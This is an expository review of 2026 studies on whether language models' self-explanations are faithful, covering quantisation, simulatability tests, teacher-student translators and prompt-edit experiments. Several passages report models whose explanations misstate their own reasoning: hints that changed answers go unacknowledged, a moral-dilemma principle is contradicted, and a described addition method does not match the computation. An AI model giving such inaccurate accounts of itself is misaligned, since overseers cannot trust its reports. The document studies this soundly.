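Developers often quantise a model before using it, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects explanations from six Llama and Qwen models that reasoned step by step before answering. Faithfulness fell by at most 3.9 percent on average, but by far more for some combinations.

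When Qwen2.5-14B was quantized to one 4-bit format, the share of its explanations that passed a bias test on e-SNLI fell from 90.0 to 41.8 percent. With another 4-bit format, it rose to 93.0 percent. CC-SHAP, a second measure that compares the attributions of the answer and the explanation, rose from 0.819 to 0.895 for the first format, which would mean that the same explanations had become more faithful. Two developers who each used only one of these measures could have drawn opposite conclusions about that format.

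In a study with 48 people, ratings of the explanations' trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5 percent after quantisation. Wang and colleagues recommend checking explanations for each intended use. Where faithfulness matters, they favour a large quantised model over a small one at full precision.

### The argument that existing tests don't suit self-explanations

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that standard faithfulness tests rely on assumptions that fail for large language models. They give three reasons but no experiments of their own.

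Their first point is that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single run proves little. This is a good objection to experiments that run each prompt once, as Young's did, but repeated sampling addresses it. Lanham and colleagues used 100 chains of thought per question, and Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 responses.

They also point out that trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter an answer, so a hint might seem influential when any edit would have had the same effect. Making a neutral edit as a control can measure this. If, for example, the neutral edit changed 6 percent of answers, spread evenly over the other three options, about 2 percent would land on the hinted option by chance. The hints in Young's experiment moved between 20 and 45 percent of answers to the hinted option, depending on the model, so a chance rate of 2 percent would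 explain only a small part of the effect.

The last objection is that a model may answer from memory after the analyst deletes the relevant text, or refuse because the shortened text looks strange. Deletion tests have this problem, but hint tests add text instead, and the tests by Lanham and colleagues change only the reasoning and leave the question intact. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation that attributed it to the deleted words. Their objections are good reasons to improve and combine the tests, but they don't show that faithfulness tests in general are unsuitable.

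They also write that faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the explanation, because asking for a reason can change the answer. The opposite is true of a chain of thought, where the reason can be faithful only because it can affect the answer.

The researchers propose also judging explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. A doctor could use a model's arguments for and against a diagnosis without believing that they describe its computation. This seems sensible if the doctor can check the arguments independently. However, the researchers agree that nobody can safely rely on an unfaithful explanation to find out why a model made a mistake, so developers still need ways to test for faithfulness.

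### Output tokens

WT5's users can skip the explanation, but a model that reasons first must finish its reasoning before it can answer, and the answer may depend on that reasoning.

In Young's experiment, models reasoned at length before choosing one of four options, with medians ranging from 827 to 3,818 tokens depending on the model. At 100 tokens per second, that takes about 8 to 38 seconds. Sampling 16 responses in the hope that one mentions a hidden influence would take at least 13,000 tokens, even with the model that wrote the least.

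Longer reasoning wasn't reliably more faithful. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 951 tokens and acknowledged 84.9 percent of the hints that had changed its answers. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote four times as much but acknowledged 56.9 percent.

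## Experiments that compare explanations by how well they predict the model

An explanation that captures how a model works should help someone predict its output for other inputs. For example, if the masculine noun "leraar" led the Dutch translator to write "his", an observer who knows this should expect a gender-neutral noun to make "her" more likely, as it did. In counterfactual simulation, an observer (a person or another model) sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed input. As in other simulatability tests, the score is how much the explanation improves the observer's accuracy. In teacher-student evaluation, the observer is a second network that learns to imitate the model.

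Such tests can compare attributed sentences and written reasoning on the same scale. However, an explanation can also help an observer predict the model by giving information about the task or the answer that has little to do with how the model works.

### Attribution maps in a student translator

In March 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues published a teacher-student comparison for encoder-decoder translators. The teacher was a trained model, either Marian-MT with 74 million parameters or mBART with 610 million. For each sentence pair, they computed a map that scores how much each source word contributes to each target word. They then trained a new translator, the student, on 220,000 pairs and fed the maps into its attention layers.

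The experiments tested attention, value zeroing and six gradient methods. Among these, DeepLIFT compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, and gradient SHAP averages gradients over random baselines. Layer gradient × activation applies the input × gradient method to the encoder's last layer instead of the input words.

An attention layer computes a score a for each pair of positions before it converts the scores into weights. With e for the map's value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the researchers combined the two in four ways: a + e, a × e, (a + e)/2, or e alone. Suppose a student gives three words scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the map gives them 0.2, 1 and 0:

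| Combination | New scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Add | 3.2, 3, 1 | 0.52, 0.42, 0.06 |
| Multiply | 0.6, 2, 0 | 0.18, 0.72, 0.10 |
| Average | 1.6, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 |
| Replace | 0.2, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.20 |

Multiplication shifts the most weight to the word with the highest value in the map. It doesn't remove the third word, because a score of 0 still produces a positive weight.

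Multiplication also gave the best translations. Without maps, the students scored about 26 BLEU from German into English, 27 from French and 41 from Arabic. These are the gains with multiplication:

| Attribution method | Marian-MT: German | French | Arabic | mBART: German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 20.0 | 28.8 | 25.6 | 12.9 | 32.6 | 32.7 |
| Value zeroing | 19.9 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 25.3 | 35.9 | 33.7 |
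| Layer gradient × activation | 11.8 | 15.1 | 16.7 | 6.2 | 15.8 | 18.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.6 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 2.7 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 8.3 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Saliency | 8.0 | 10.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 | 10.9 | 13.8 |
| Input × gradient | 7.9 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 2.1 | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| Gradient SHAP | 3.3 | 6.5 | 7.3 | −1.2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

Attention and value zeroing ranked highest for Marian-MT, and layer gradient × activation came third. For mBART, value zeroing ranked highest in all three languages. mBART's attention falls heavily on the last source token, and its attention maps lowered the German score by one to two points with every combination method except multiplication.

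The ranking depends partly on choices other than the method. Input × gradient and layer gradient × activation use the same formula, but applying it at the encoder's last layer instead of the input raised the German gain for Marian-MT from 7.9 to 11.8.

### How a map can give away the translation

A gain of 20 BLEU points is far more than one would expect from a better explanation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed each map from the reference translation and gave it to the student during both training and testing. They call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods. A map contains no target words, but it can indicate how many there are and which source word each one came from. A student with a reasonable vocabulary could score well by translating the source words in that order.

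The researchers also tried random maps, which lowered BLEU by two to three points, and nearly diagonal ones, which lowered it by three to four. So the student doesn't benefit from just any map. But these maps contain no information about the particular translation, so we can't tell from them whether the useful maps helped by describing the teacher or by revealing the answer.

In 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave student models maps that marked every pair of source and target words sharing a part of speech. A tagging program supplied the tags, so these maps did not explain any translation model. They raised French–English BLEU from 28.8 to 43.5, while attention maps raised it to 40.0. They also beat attention maps for Spanish–Italian, though not for German–English or English–Danish. A map can therefore be very useful to a student model just because it was made using the target sentence.

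In another version of the 2026 experiment, the student had to reproduce the teacher's translation instead of a human one, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. The best maps raised BLEU from 54.6 to 75.4 for German, from 53.4 to 83.0 for French and from 59.5 to 82.8 for Arabic, and the methods ranked in much the same order. However, each map still came from the output the student was trying to predict.

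### Whether the test favours attention

Feeding maps into attention layers may favor methods whose maps resemble attention. To investigate this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer, the Attributor, to reproduce each method's maps from the source and target sentences. The better it identified a method's top three source words for each target word, the more that method's maps helped the student. The correlation with BLEU was between 0.88 and 0.97.

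The researchers conclude that the student benefits from explanations it can imitate. This explains the ranking well, but it also makes the ranking weaker evidence of faithfulness. A gradient map could describe the teacher accurately and still be too diffuse for the student's attention layers to use. When Li and colleagues gave proxy models the highest-ranked words instead of a map, attention often did worse than gradients. The order of the methods seems to depend on how the student or proxy model receives the explanation.

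The results also depend on where the maps are inserted. All the gains in the table came from inserting them in the encoder's self-attention, in which source words attend to one another. Cross-attention links source words to target words, as the maps do, but most maps inserted there lowered BLEU, and the largest gain was 4.7. The researchers suspect that once the student's translation departs from the reference, the rest of the map refers to the wrong words. If so, each map is specific to one translation.

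### Attributions and written reasons on the same questions

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared attributions with reasons the models wrote themselves. They studied three decoder-only models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. Both questions in a pair concern the same Wikipedia passage, and some of the questions can't be answered from it. The judge, GPT-5-mini, received both questions and the model's answer to the first, then predicted the model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

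MExGen supplied the attributions, and a template put them into words by stating that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence or word. In a further condition, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attributions in more fluent English. For the written reasons, each model either explained its answer afterwards or reasoned step by step first. These are the gains in percentage points, counting only predictions that exactly matched the model's answer:

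| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Attributed sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attributed sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reason after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Rewritten attribution | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Attributed word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Llama's chains of thought led the judge to correct 332 wrong predictions and to change 43 correct ones to wrong ones. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The judge first guessed 1890. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it changed its prediction to "no answer", which matched the model's answer. The chains of thought averaged 31 words, compared with 26 for the reasons Llama wrote afterwards, so length doesn't explain their advantage.

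The judge's prompts did not include the passage, so an explanation that quoted it gave the judge facts that could help with the second question, whichever model the judge was predicting. This might explain why fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit. In one example, the attributed sentence mentioned both an invention in 1804 and a patent in 1805, but the rewritten version kept only the patent, which was the subject of the first question.

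For Llama, the sentence selected by attribution gave a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a randomly chosen one. This is evidence that MExGen finds informative sentences, but the judge may have used them to learn about the passage rather than about Llama. The result also depended heavily on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from attributed sentences fell to 3.9 points, while chain of thought still gave 17.9.

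### One model's reasoning as a guide to another

Hong and Roth tested how much of the benefit was specific to a model by giving the judge one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict a different model:

| Model to predict | Llama's reasoning | Mistral's reasoning | Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

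Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, against 24.0 for Llama itself. That comparison mixes models that are easier and harder to predict, so it is fairer to compare within each row of the table. There, another model's reasoning gave between 79 and 98 percent of the gain from the model's own. Qwen has no access to Llama's computation, so the judge probably learned mostly about the passage and the question, as Hong and Roth also conclude. The remaining 2 to 21 percent is an upper estimate of what the reasoning revealed about the individual model.

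They also ran a teacher-student test that prevents leakage at test time. Two copies of Qwen2.5-3B learned to imitate a larger model's answers, and one of them also learned its explanations. Both then answered new questions from the passage alone. Training on Llama's chains of thought improved the match with Llama's answers by 15.3 points. With Mistral, the gain was only 3.3 points, less than the 4.3 from reasons written after the answer. Attributed sentences, which had helped the judge a lot, changed the results by between −1.0 and 0.2 points.

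The gain for Llama can't come from explanations that give away test answers, because the student received none. But the student may simply have learned to read passages more carefully, which would bring its answers closer to those of any competent model.

### Self-explanations from 18 models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, reports a much broader test of self-explanations. The researchers expect hint tests to lose their value as models become more capable and stop falling for hints, so they wanted a measure that would stay informative. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions.

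Most of the questions came from six tabular datasets of real records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and staff turnover. A program turned each record into a short description. The second question in a pair described another record that differed in at most two features, such as a similar patient in a different age group. Real records avoided the odd inputs that random word insertions produce. A seventh dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

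Five other models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their accuracy. The score, called normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 70.4 to 81.2 percent. This removed 10.8 of the 29.6 points of error, so the NSG was 36.5 percent, the highest of all 18 models. Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest, at 11.0 percent. These are net figures, since some explanations turned correct predictions into wrong ones.

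NSG did not always rise with model size. In the Qwen 3 family, it rose steadily from 11.0 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6 percent at 32 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 17.5 percent at 1 billion to 36.5 percent at 4 billion, then levelled off. The commercial models showed no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8 percent, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4 percent. The 75-model study by Siegel and colleagues, which used a different kind of test, found steadier improvement with size.

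The subject affected NSG more than the model's size did. Average NSG was 42.8 percent for diabetes and 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent on the dilemmas, so its explanations made predictions considerably worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men, which contradicted that principle.

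The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. The rate was 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B. This definition can include cases where predictors were already wrong before reading the explanation, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

To test whether any plausible explanation would help a predictor as much as the model's own, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in every family, by margins ranging from 1.7 points of NSG for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

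A model's own explanations have a consistent but small advantage over borrowed ones. GPT-5's own explanations scored 35.9 percent and the borrowed ones 31.7 percent. Across the five families, borrowed explanations provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit, much like the borrowed reasoning in Hong and Roth's experiment. The remaining advantage doesn't require introspection either. A model that generally treats age as the main risk factor for heart disease will probably mention age in its explanation and rely on it in its next answer, even if it can't observe its own computation.

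Borrowed explanations may also have worked so well because they reduced a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, predictors too often predicted that a changed record would change the answer. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 38.8 percent of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and explanations reduced the rate to 20.4 percent. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have made it less likely to predict a change.

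Better predictors also gained less from the explanations. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, removing 23 percent of its errors, compared with 34 percent for Qwen3-32B. NSG therefore depends on the predictor as well as the explanation.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent. The measured NSG was 35.6 percent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

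For the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user were more predictive than the chains of thought, the reverse of Hong and Roth's result. The predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts of the chains of thought, which averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations. Hong and Roth's chains of thought were short and quoted facts that the judge couldn't otherwise see.

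### Predictions by people

All these experiments used models as observers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does too, citing a correlation between such scores and people's judgements of how useful an explanation is, although Hase and colleagues found little relation between people's ratings and leakage-adjusted simulatability. The paper uses only explanations made of input words, because these add no information to the input. That safeguard works only if the observer is given the whole input, and Hong and Roth's judge was not.

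*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked people to predict how a "robot", actually GPT-4, would answer yes-or-no questions. The study used 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each. Some follow-ups made a small change, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds". Participants predicted more accurately when they could read the robot's explanation. However, they predicted first without the explanation and then with it, so a second look at the question may account for some of the improvement.

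The same study and the June experiment had different results on which kind of reason is better. With model judges, chains of thought raised accuracy by an average of 30.2 points for a weaker judge and 14.9 for a stronger one, while reasons written after the answer raised it by 31.5 and 15.6. Step-by-step reasoning may have had no advantage because the study's questions drew on general knowledge instead of a hidden passage. The large gains should also be read with some caution, because an explanation could raise the score just by making the judge more willing to answer. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right on only 40.5 percent of one set of yes-or-no questions, which is below chance, presumably because it often declined to guess.

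### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

When a model answers questions about patients or passages, the possible reasons for its answers are fairly obvious. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for behaviour whose causes nobody knew in advance. Their system reads a model's responses to prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and flags unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what makes the behaviour more or less frequent.

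In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the parameters to a and b without changing the calculation, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult one of three tools for reading hidden states: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders, or sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active features. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from two other companies and after an automated search for better ways to use the tools.

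The tools' output did affect the predictions, but it misled the predictor about as often as it helped. It usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour in question without connecting them, a weakness that probes share. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The improvement carried over to new cases, a different source of prompts and hint tests. Training models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. A yes-or-no answer about a proposed edit is less helpful than an explanation, because someone has to think of the edit first.

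### Predicting a model without describing it

Proponents of simulatability as a measure of faithfulness argue that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria behind a decision, and that those criteria should carry over to similar inputs. This requirement is sensible, and an explanation that never helps anyone predict the model's behavior has little practical value. But a high simulatability score doesn't establish faithfulness, because predictions can improve for other reasons.

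For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds, the school method of carrying the 1, didn't match its computation. An observer who believed the description could still predict the model's answers to similar sums very well, since the school method and the model's method both give 95 for 36 plus 59. An accurate account of the lookup features would be harder to use and no better at predicting these answers.

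The school method may be a good enough explanation for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's sums, but a developer trying to fix an error needs one that also works when the model departs from the correct method. Gemma's mistake about randomNum is a better test of that. An observer who understands the code would expect Gemma to give the correct range under either set of names, and only one who knows that the names caused the error would expect renaming to remove it.
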